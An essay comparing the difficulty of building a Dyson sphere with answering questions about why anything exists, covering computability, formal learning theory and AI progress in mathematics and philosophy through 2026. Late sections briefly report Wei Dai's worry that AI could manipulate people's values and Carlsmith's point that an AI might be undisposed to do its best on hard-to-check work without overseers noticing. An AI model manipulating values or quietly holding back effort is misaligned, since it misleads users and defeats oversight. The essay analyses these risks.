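If a yes-or-no question has an answer, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody ever finds out which. This applies to the question of whether there had to be something. In 1859, for example, a program that printed "yes" would have correctly answered whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, although nobody proved it until November 2026.

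The argument also covers questions with longer answers. If the full explanation of why anything exists filled a million pages, it would be about two gigabytes of text, and a program that already contained it could print it within minutes. If there is no explanation, no program can print one, however many steps it runs.

A Dyson sphere is a single project, so the argument also applies to it. If some series of commands to mining machines and launchers would build the sphere, some program prints those commands. The right commands may depend on sensor readings, but a large enough table could cover every case. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes such a table for conversation. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is sure the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length,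 with the reply a person would give next. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that converses like a person exists in the mathematical sense.

"Computationally harder than a Dyson sphere" therefore has no literal meaning, since both tasks are trivial by the standard definition.

Aaronson uses the table against Penrose's claim that no computer could match human mathematicians. Penrose had answered that a computer might contain the right statements by luck, and asked how we could tell which computer to trust. This defends his claim poorly, because it gives up on judging computers by what they do. But not knowing which to trust is the problem with the program that prints the answer. Anyone could write one program for each candidate explanation of existence, and nobody would know which to believe.

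Aaronson's essay also includes a story in which a time traveller dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare, who publishes them, and the traveller later learns them from the published copies. The story is consistent, yet nobody did the work of writing *Hamlet*. Deutsch concluded that such stories violate the common assumption that knowledge needs some process to create it. Someone who wrote a program to print the answer would first have had to find it, and a useful measure of difficulty has to count that work.

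### Turning one question into many

One way to measure the difficulty of a single question is to treat it as part of a family of questions. Aaronson does this to explain what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, but nobody would say that mathematicians knew it. They had a fast method for writing out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 for every k, but no method that provably finds the next prime as quickly. Similarly, "the true explanation of why anything exists" may describe exactly one explanation without telling anyone what it is.

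Some questions about being extend naturally to a family of questions. For example, we can ask how many objects exist when n blocks float in space, rather than just six. If blocks never compose anything, the answer is n, and if they always do, it is 2ⁿ − 1. If they compose something whenever they touch, we have to count every connected group, and no known method does this quickly for all arrangements. So the family can be computationally hard, but only once someone has chosen a rule for when blocks compose something, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

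"Does this program have experiences?" is another family of questions, one for each program. If having experiences depended only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs had experiences while others did not, the question would be undecidable by Rice's theorem. But even a method that correctly identified every program with experiences would not explain why any of them have experiences.

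It is hard to find a family of questions that includes "why does anything exist?", because there is only one reality to ask about. Aaronson mentions a milder form of this problem with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. People can talk for only a limited time, so it isn't clear that the test makes sense for conversations of unlimited length. Critics of complexity theory also object that a result about ever-larger inputs need not imply anything about the sizes people care about. This objection is decisive for a question that comes in only one size, but it is a modest worry for problems such as factory scheduling, which come in many sizes.

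### Measuring the length of an argument

Proof length can measure the difficulty of a single statement, because once we fix the axioms and rules, the statement's shortest proof has a definite number of symbols. In 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try every string of that length, but with n = 1,000 and only two possible symbols there are about 10³⁰¹ strings, while the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

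Gödel imagined a machine that needed only about kn or kn² steps, where k is a constant. A mathematician could set n so high that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the statement. The machine would replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions, "apart from the postulation of axioms", as Gödel added in a footnote.

That exception covers most of what philosophers dispute about being. Someone who accepts as an axiom that a necessary being exists can prove in a line or two that there had to be something, but the proof won't persuade anyone who rejects the axiom. Many of the best-known arguments about existence fit on a page, so their length doesn't explain why philosophers disagree.

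For the Dyson sphere, the nearest equivalent is the length of the shortest full set of instructions. The length of the shortest program that produces a given text is called the text's Kolmogorov complexity, regardless of how long the program takes to run. The number of collectors hardly affects this length, because a program can repeat one design. But the measure depends on the programming language, just as the length of a proof depends on the axioms. If a language had a one-letter command that printed the plans for a Dyson sphere, the instructions would be one letter long.

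### Measuring the cost of the search

The number of guesses needed to find an answer depends heavily on what the searcher learns from a wrong guess. Suppose the answer is a string of 1,000 bits. If the searcher learns only whether each guess is right or wrong, finding the string may take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ guesses. If the searcher learns how many bits are correct, they can change one bit at a time and see whether that number rises or falls, which takes about 1,000 guesses.

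Aaronson makes a similar comparison when discussing evolution. Tornadoes could in principle assemble an aircraft from scrap, but the number needed would grow exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good designs in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, because each generation keeps the partial improvements of the one before.

The builders of a Dyson sphere get feedback on partial progress, because a collector that half works still supplies some power, but a philosopher who has half of the correct explanation of existence has no instrument to detect that.

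Thane Ruthenis, an essayist on AI, gives a more general reason why philosophy might need more computation than engineering. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis identifies the core of philosophical thinking as the search for a new ontology, meaning a compact set of concepts that accurately predicts some part of the world. Good concepts make the remaining details nearly independent of one another. For example, once we know a gear's material and how fast it is spinning, examining one patch of it tells us little more about the other patches.

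To find such concepts, people have to try many possibilities and discard most of them. Applying the concepts is more direct, as when engineers turn the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers. Ruthenis points out that a new way of modelling part of the world usually takes an entire scientific field to develop, while a single competent researcher can apply it.

This is a reasonable description of much of the history of science, but applying known concepts can also be extremely hard. Chess players already have every concept they need, but the time it takes to decide who wins still grows exponentially with the size of the board. Building a Dyson sphere might also need some new concepts, perhaps for organising an industry that runs without people.

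The search that Ruthenis describes also requires many examples to learn from and a way to reject bad candidates. Chemists can test a new concept on thousands of reactions, but anyone who asks why reality exists has only one example. If two sets of concepts predict the same observations, accuracy can't help choose between them. A longer search would then find more candidates without eliminating any.

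### Measuring the cost of checking

A computer could quickly check an argument about being if it were written in a formal language, just as it checks a mathematical proof. But this would show only that the conclusion follows from the premises. There is no agreed procedure for checking the premises, so the total computation needed to check the argument is undefined.

Aaronson doubts that every philosophical problem has a computational side. Complexity theory tends not to help when we only want to know whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of reasoning between them. A program that stops after 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps has as definite an outcome as one that stops after ten. The same seems true of Leibniz's question. If some reason made it inevitable that something would exist, it did so even if the deduction takes more steps than any computer could perform. The number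 of steps affects only whether anyone could find the reason or follow the deduction.

### Philosophy as a debate without a last round

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, suggests that philosophy is a slow but possibly universal method of solving problems, which people use when they have no established method. If it can solve every problem in some very large class, the method's computational complexity must be at least as high as that of the hardest problem in the class.

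This conclusion is about the method's worst case. A computer can run programs that take billions of years, but it can still add two and two easily. In the same way, a universal method might deal quickly with the question of why anything exists. Wei Dai's evidence that philosophy is universal is also weak, since it is mainly the absence of any reason to think otherwise.

Wei Dai also compares philosophy to a debate in which people answer arguments with counterarguments, and no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every question. In mathematics, a proof can end the debate, perhaps after a couple more rounds in which others find and repair mistakes. Extra rounds can add difficulty, as in chess. To prove that White can win a position, we have to show that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another good move, and so on to the end of the game.

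The length of philosophical debates is only weak evidence of high computational complexity. Everyone can recognise checkmate in chess, but if nobody agrees on how to judge a debate, further rounds may bring it no closer to an end. People can also argue indefinitely because they start from different premises or because their question is confused.

The history of philosophy also makes the subject look harder than it is. Ruthenis notes that physics, economics and psychology all began within philosophy and became separate fields once researchers had good ways to study them. The problems still called philosophical are mostly those that nobody has found a good way to study.

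Wei Dai's last comparison is with a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary Turing machine, it can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct, even if the machine never halts. Yes-or-no problems that such a machine can solve are called decidable in the limit.

This fits the way philosophers keep revising their views, but it assumes that the revisions will eventually stop at the right answer. For a thousand years, a machine that switched between "yes" and "no" forever could look the same as one that eventually settled on the right answer.

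If philosophers do work like such a machine, a developer might try to speed up their work by training an AI on their arguments. Wei Dai objects that people's thinking changes in ways nobody observes, and that those changes affect which arguments they later propose and accept. An AI trained on the visible arguments might not reach the answers people would have reached. A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they came to agree. Wei Dai replied that they could all fail on a type of problem nobody had thought to test.

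### What evidence can settle

Formal learning theory makes the idea of eventually settling on the truth precise. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold began it in the 1960s, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly developed it into a general theory of inquiry. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology*, Kelly's programme treats scientific questions the way computer scientists treat formal ones. Kelly (2016) writes in *Learning theory and epistemology* that learning problems, too, can be "easy, hard, or unsolvable".

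In this theory, an investigator receives an endless series of observations and gives an opinion after each one. A hypothesis is true or false of the whole series. It is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations guarantees it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations contradicts it. It is decidable in the limit if some method eventually reaches the right opinion and keeps it, whatever the observations are.

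Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, give examples of each kind. They assume that every swan or particle that matters will eventually appear in the data.

| Hypothesis | What the evidence can do |
|---|---|
| The first swan is white | Verify it or refute it |
| Some swan is not white | Verify it if it is true |
| All swans are white | Refute it if it is false |
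| There are exactly 37 kinds of elementary particle | Decide it in the limit, but not always with certainty |
| There are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle | Not decide it, even in the limit |

For the hypothesis about 37 kinds, an investigator can answer "no" until physicists have found 37, "yes" while the total stays at 37, and "no" for good if they find another. The investigator changes the answer at most twice and always ends up right.

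Caution can keep an investigator from reaching the right answer. Someone who says that all swans are white until a black one appears will end up with the right answer either way, while someone who waits for certainty will never give the right answer if all swans are white. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) puts it, borrowing from William James, "no bell tolls" when an investigator arrives at the truth.

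Difficulty in this sense is separate from difficulty in computing. Kelly and Schulte, in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, study theories that a computer can test but whose predictions it can't compute. A theory might, for example, predict that nature displays a list of numbers in which the nth number is how many steps the nth computer program takes before stopping, or 0 if it never stops. No computer could predict the whole list, because that would solve the halting problem.

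A computer could still refute the theory if it were false. Whenever a positive number appeared, the computer would run the program for that many steps to check whether it stopped exactly then. Whenever a 0 appeared, it would keep running the program in the background and reject the theory if the program ever stopped. The computer might therefore keep the theory long after the data had contradicted it. Schulte and Juhl report that this delay is unavoidable for some theories. A computer that dropped every theory as soon as the data contradicted it could not decide those theories even in the limit.

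### Whether matter is infinitely divisible

Immanuel Kant discussed several questions on which pure reason seems to support two opposite answers. According to C. D. Broad (1955), one of them is whether matter is finitely or infinitely divisible. Kelly treats this question about what exists as a problem about evidence. Schulte and Juhl present a modern version, the question of whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Each year, physicists report whether they have discovered a new kind.

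No method is certain to end up with the right answer. To see why, choose any method and imagine a demon that controls the reports:

1. The demon reports a new kind of particle every year until the method says "infinitely many".
2. It then reports no new particles until the method says "finitely many".
3. It goes back to the first step and repeats the process.

If the method settles on "finitely many", the demon keeps reporting new particles forever. If the method settles on "infinitely many", the demon never reports another particle. The method is wrong in both cases, and if it keeps changing its answer, it never settles. The demon is only a way of describing a series of reports that could occur without it. Every possible method fails on some such series.

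The proof uses the same reversal as the proof of the halting theorem, but it doesn't depend on how the method works or how many steps the method takes. A superintelligence would therefore fail too, even if it could solve the halting problem.

An investigator can solve half of the problem by saying "infinitely many" in any year with a discovery and "finitely many" in every other year. If the number of kinds is finite, the investigator will be right every year after the last discovery. This works because "finitely many" means "none, or at most one, or at most two, and so on", and evidence can refute each item on that list if it is false. By a theorem of Kelly's, a hypothesis is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its opposite can be written as a list of this type. "Infinitely many" cannot be written this way, so whether the number of kinds is finite or infinite is not decidable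 in the limit.

The result also depends on what the investigator already knows. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two hypotheses, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. No finite number of swans could refute either one. But if we know that one of them is true, we can eventually settle on it by changing our answer whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Similarly, a superintelligence that had good reason to believe there were at most 100 kinds of particle would already have its answer, though it would need evidence for the theory that set the maximum.

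Counting kinds of particle is an imperfect substitute for asking whether matter is infinitely divisible. There might be infinitely many kinds of particle, none with parts, or just one kind, with each particle made of smaller ones of the same kind, without end. A closer version would have physicists report each year whether they had found parts inside the smallest things they knew of. The demon argument also applies to these reports.

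A further difficulty is that physicists need higher energies to examine smaller distances, and at about 10⁻³⁵ metres the energy needed would probably collapse into a black hole. If so, someone who began with a one-metre rod could observe at most about 116 halvings. The question of what physicists will observe would then have a definite answer, but no evidence could show whether matter has still smaller parts.

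### Applying the theory to questions about being

Schulte and Juhl use "something will be observed" as an example of a hypothesis that is certain from the start, since it is true of every possible series of observations. By this standard, whether anything exists is about the easiest question possible. But the definitions concern hypotheses about what will be observed, so they don't apply directly to the question of why something exists. They apply to a proposed explanation only if it predicts some observations and excludes others, as Parfit thought a few such explanations might.

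Some rival answers, such as the many-worlds and de Broglie–Bohm theories, predict exactly the same observations, which makes them even harder to decide between than the two answers about particles. Even without a demon, a method that receives the same observations in both cases has to give the same opinion in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

Clark Glymour made this argument about the structure of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that some possible arrangements of mental modules would respond identically to every stimulus, so no amount of such evidence could distinguish them. Jeffrey Bub then showed that, under certain restrictive assumptions about how the modules connect, a complete record of behaviour would reveal the structure of a normal mind. Chalmers's proposed laws linking experience to information could similarly limit the possibilities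 that an investigator of consciousness has to consider. As with the particles, the investigator would need some reason to accept the laws.

Learning theory also reveals a gap in Wei Dai's comparison of philosophy to a machine that revises its output. Suppose historians record each century whether the majority view among philosophers on some question has changed. The claim that the changes will eventually stop has the same form as the claim that there are only finitely many kinds of particle. Unless we know more about how philosophers reason, no method is certain to determine, even in the limit, whether philosophy is the kind of process Wei Dai describes.

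### Comparing the two tasks

The table compares a Dyson sphere with a question about being under each of the four meanings of "harder". "Established" means calculation, proof or observation supports the entry. "Depends" means the entry varies with the reason philosophers have not yet answered the question.

| Meaning of "harder" | Building a Dyson sphere | Answering a question about being |
|---|---|---|
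| Energy and matter | Established: up to 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to take Mercury apart, and much less with very light collectors | Unknown: philosophers have used very little, but nobody knows what an answer would take |
| Computing steps | Unknown: probably manageable, because most of the work is repetition | Depends: no figure is possible without agreed axioms or an agreed test |
| Evidence | Partly established: builders can test collectors and orbits as they go, but nobody has tested an industry that runs without people | Established where rival answers predict the same observations, since no evidence can decide between them; otherwise depends |
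| Recognising success | Established: anyone can measure the power or the infrared light | Established that no agreed test exists today; whether there could be one depends |

Building a Dyson sphere would take far more energy and matter than any philosophy has so far. That could change if answering a question about being required an enormous search, since a superintelligence might then want a Dyson sphere to power its computers. It is also easier to recognise a finished sphere than a correct answer. This last comparison is the most secure of the four because it relies only on the observation that philosophers have no accepted test for a correct answer.

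The other entries could change completely with the diagnosis. If philosophers have not finished reasoning, someone might find a one-page proof, from premises everyone accepts, that there had to be something. The proof would need little energy and no new observations, and a computer could check it in seconds, so the question would be easier than the sphere in all four ways. If people lack the right concepts, the resources needed would depend on how the searching mind forms new ones, and nobody can estimate that yet. If the question is confused, the work might be to find a translation between the rival views, as with the six blocks.

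If existence is a brute fact, the correct answer to why anything exists is "there is no reason", which takes little intelligence to give. The hard part would be ruling out every other explanation.

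## How AI has done in mathematics and in philosophy

AI systems solved dozens of long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, but by October nobody had documented a clear case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. Neither subject needs much energy, material or laboratory time, so shortages of these can't explain the difference. The difference might come from how easily people can check the answers, from what AI companies train their systems to do, or from the questions themselves.

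### The record in mathematics

A few years ago, people mocked AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. By the middle of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems solved 32 of the top 100. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and at least 70 times the average rate for those years. The previous record for a single year was four.

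The count has weaknesses, but they seem too small to explain a seventyfold increase. Papers may mention a problem often because it is famous or useful as an assumption, so the ranking is a poor guide to difficulty. One proof can settle several related problems at once. Problems solved in the 1990s had fewer years to collect mentions as open problems, which could make earlier decades look less productive. People did some of the recent work with heavy help from AI, so the figure doesn't measure what AI can do alone.

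OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of the success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

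The results included 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which had AI models compare open problems in pairs to rank them by importance. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus, but it is a useful second opinion because it doesn't depend only on how often papers mention a problem.

Only 78 of the model's 372 results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

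The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be the standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π.

For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 2.2 × 10¹², or about one part in eight billion.

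Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof on 20 November, found it with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then guided the search towards a setting where two ideas looked likely to combine. He says that one of Claude's suggestions, near the end, was crucial.

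The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. It passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have yet to work out why.

Earlier in the autumn, AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It says that the error in the estimate grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power below 1, though that power may be larger than the ½ in the full hypothesis. Earlier theorems had not ruled out errors that grow faster than every such power. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.

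The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most are too easy, too hard or too isolated to teach anyone anything. Choosing worthwhile problems is also part of mathematics, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure it.

### Searching without a human judge

A system that proposes thousands of proofs needs a way to discard the bad ones. In Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and the statement it proves is a "type", which specifies what code counts as a proof. A proof of "A and B" must supply a proof of A and a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" must supply a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that the code has the right type by applying a short list of rules, which doesn't require understanding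 the ideas in the proof.

An AI system can therefore write a proof, check it in Lean, and try again if Lean reports an error. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof. The website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems and uses a proof checker to determine which solutions count. It lists 57,410 problems, including 1,939 already written in Lean.

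Reliable checking matters more as the search gets longer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct. With Lean, a system can make a million attempts and keep only the thousand or so correct ones. Suppose instead that a judge accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. The judge would accept about 50 wrong attempts for each correct one, so only about 2% of the accepted attempts would be correct, however many the system made.

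Solutions to some problems can be checked without a written proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with its own program for testing proposed solutions. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1s and −1s. If you multiply any two rows entry by entry and add up the results, the total must be zero. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, but testing one of them takes about 150 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

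People still have to check that a Lean proof is about the right statement. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, so a carelessly written theorem can be much easier to prove than the one its author intended. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) makes the general point that a Lean proof does not make human scrutiny redundant.

For the Riemann hypothesis, that scrutiny took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

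1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the statement in the library.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

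Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All this gives very good reason to believe a proof that nobody has read in full.

### Tests of AI in philosophy

Philosophers are only starting to test what AI can do in their subject. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, set up a competition for essays written mainly by AI. They aim to measure AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession.

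*AI Philosophy Competition* allows each entrant up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. Entrants may guide the AI to some extent and must report how they produced each essay. The judges are philosophers, including Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

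A strong winning essay would show that AI can produce good philosophy with some human help, but not how often it does, because entrants can generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three. The judges can also admire an essay without believing its conclusion, as philosophers often do with each other's work.

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes another test, in which the philosopher David Freeborn gave various AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire that professional philosophers had answered about the main questions in their field. This is a good way to find out what views models express, but even if they all agreed, that would be weak evidence that the views are true, because the models learned from much of the same writing.

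### How far philosophers agree

About 1,800 philosophers took part in the 2020 survey. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each of the two most popular answers to some of its questions.

| Question | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|
| What can we know about the external world? | It exists and we can know about it (80%) | It depends on minds (7%) |
| Does God exist? | No (67%) | Yes (19%) |
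| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes (62%) | No (30%) |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism (59%) | Yes, but it is not compatible with determinism (19%) |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (52%) | No (32%) |

Specialists don't always agree with other philosophers. In a 2009 survey, more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers surveyed. The specialists may know the arguments better, or religious people may be more likely to enter the field. It is unclear whose verdicts a developer should use to train an AI system.

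Chalmers discussed the 2009 results in a 2015 paper, *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* Only one of the survey's 30 questions had an answer that more than 80% of respondents favoured. Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less on the truth about the big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have in their fields, though they have made other kinds of progress, such as new ideas and better arguments.

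Philosophers do sometimes agree that a theory is wrong. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published examples of people who have a justified true belief but don't seem to have knowledge. In a similar example, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Most philosophers concluded that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, but they still disagree about what else it requires.

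### Strohmaier's case for AI-driven philosophy

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier predicts that AI systems will come to drive a large part of philosophical research. Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at the University of Cambridge, agrees with sceptics that AI-written papers are often atrocious and tend to dwell on minor technical points. But existing models could already help by translating published theories into formal logic, searching for counterexamples and finding relevant claims in distant parts of the literature.

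Scale is central to this argument. A philosopher working on a question in metaphysics may also need semantics, epistemology and physics, and no individual can keep up with all of them. AI agents could follow thousands of connections between fields. There would always be another counterexample to try, so more computing would keep producing better results. Philosophy would become "capital-intensive", meaning that its progress would depend heavily on expensive equipment.

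An AI system could find these connections between fields and still leave most readers unconvinced. Suppose an argument in metaphysics relies on five premises from other areas, and 70% of philosophers accept each one. If their opinions on the five are independent, only about 17% will accept all of them.

Counterexamples in philosophy also need a judge. A program can test a counterexample in decision theory if both sides agree on the axioms. But someone has to decide whether a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has knowledge, and would have to make a similar judgment about every such case a system produced. Strohmaier recognises that formal areas such as decision theory and axiomatic metaphysics are among the most promising for AI. In other areas, AI would mainly show which positions people can consistently hold after considering the objections. That would be useful, but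 several incompatible positions might meet this standard.

AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* is more sceptical about AI based on language models. It predicts that such systems will help people organise existing debates but won't produce interesting new philosophy on their own. AI's recent discoveries in mathematics are weak evidence against this prediction, since few people expected those either.

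Another objection, made in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), is that an expert's authorship is a reason to think a text's ideas deserve attention, even if an AI could have produced exactly the same words. Approval by a journal's expert reviewers provides similar evidence. This seems right for now, but it is an argument about which papers to read first. If AI essays regularly turned out to be worth reading, their origin would stop counting against them. People don't need such evidence for a Lean proof, because they can check it whoever wrote it.

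### If technology outruns philosophy

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) warns that AI could speed up technology much more than philosophy. People with powerful new technology would then have to make far-reaching decisions before they understood what was worth aiming for. Wei Dai thinks it fairly likely that people will need at least a hundred years to solve the relevant philosophical problems.

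AI might also change people's values for the worse, either because someone used it to manipulate them or by accident. Even an obedient system could do this by asking its user about unfamiliar choices, if thinking about them distorted the user's judgement. One remedy would be to understand philosophy well enough to build an AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. But working out how philosophy makes progress is itself a philosophical problem. Wei Dai expects AI to be of little help with it if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level.

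Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion that people could ask a cooperative AI to help with philosophy before they made risky decisions. Shah also questioned whether AI would widen the gap. Shah's reasoning was that humans are only just capable of philosophy, while other animals can't do it at all, so AI might have more room to improve on us there than in technology. Shah called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

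So far, AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in philosophy, which fits Wei Dai's expectation better than Shah's. But the record covers only a few years, and Wei Dai's conclusion also depends on how much philosophy people need for a good future. When another participant suggested that they might need very little, Wei Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but thought it unwise to rely on it with human survival at stake. The worry is a good reason to work on philosophy early and put off irreversible decisions, even if the danger is smaller than Wei Dai fears.

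### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) explains why safe AI would need some philosophical skill. People learn a concept such as knowledge or harm from a limited range of cases, then have to decide how it applies to new ones. Philosophers do this by proposing a general principle, comparing it with their judgements about particular cases, and revising one or the other until they fit. AI systems will have to extend human concepts in the same way when they encounter situations unlike those in their training.

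Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that an AI needs both the capability to do philosophy that humans would endorse after reflection and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, and is therefore more concerned about the disposition. Instilling it resembles the more general problem of getting an AI to do its best on research that nobody can easily test. This might be harder in ethics, where good work is especially difficult to recognise and the right answers might depend on facts about humans.

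It is reasonable to expect AI to be capable of philosophy by default, since philosophers use many of the same reasoning skills as mathematicians. But if an AI answered a moral question poorly, an overseer might not notice. Even an overseer who did notice might not know whether the AI lacked the ability or was not disposed to use it.

Unlike some writers on AI risk, Carlsmith rejects the idea that developers need to build an AI they would trust with unlimited power, whose values would have to be exactly right. An AI that raised a difficult case with people and left the decision to them could make philosophical mistakes without causing a disaster.

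### Explaining the gap

If checking explains the gap between the two fields, AI should do well in the parts of philosophy where people agree on axioms and improve more slowly elsewhere. It should also struggle with the parts of mathematics that no program can check. For example, with Claude's help, Alpöge produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean could check, but could not produce a version that people could read. This is one case, and the proof may be unusually hard to explain, but it is informative because both tasks concerned the same theorem.

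However, AI does not need a machine-checked proof of every result. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. A model may learn good reasoning habits on problems that a program can check, then use them on problems that no program can check. If those habits carry over to philosophy, AI could get better at it even without a program like Lean to check philosophical arguments.

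Training incentives lead to a different prediction. Strohmaier notes that developers have not specialised their systems for philosophical originality. If that is the main reason for the gap, a company that paid philosophers to write and grade large numbers of arguments should see rapid improvement. But training incentives can't explain why human philosophers still disagree so much after devoting whole careers to these questions. The incentives also depend partly on how easily answers can be checked, because it costs companies less to train a model on tasks that a program can grade.

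The third possibility is that some philosophical questions have no answer, or none that evidence and argument could establish. In that case, AI might find errors in old arguments and write essays that philosophers admire, while experts remained as divided as before. Different AI systems might also reach different conclusions if their developers gave them different starting assumptions.

Differences in how well answers can be checked seem to be the best explanation of AI's record in mathematics and philosophy so far, because they also fit the human record. Mathematicians agreed about proofs long before the proof assistant Lean existed because they shared rules for what counts as a proof, while philosophers have no equally effective rules for choosing premises. This doesn't explain why philosophers lack such rules, and the reason may be the nature of the questions they ask.

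Future surveys could help separate these explanations. Suppose AI systems wrote excellent philosophy for ten years and the share of philosophers who think the mind is physical rose from 52% to 90% because former opponents found the arguments convincing. That would suggest the question had been hard for ordinary reasons. If the share stayed near 52%, a lack of philosophical skill would seem a much less likely cause of the disagreement.
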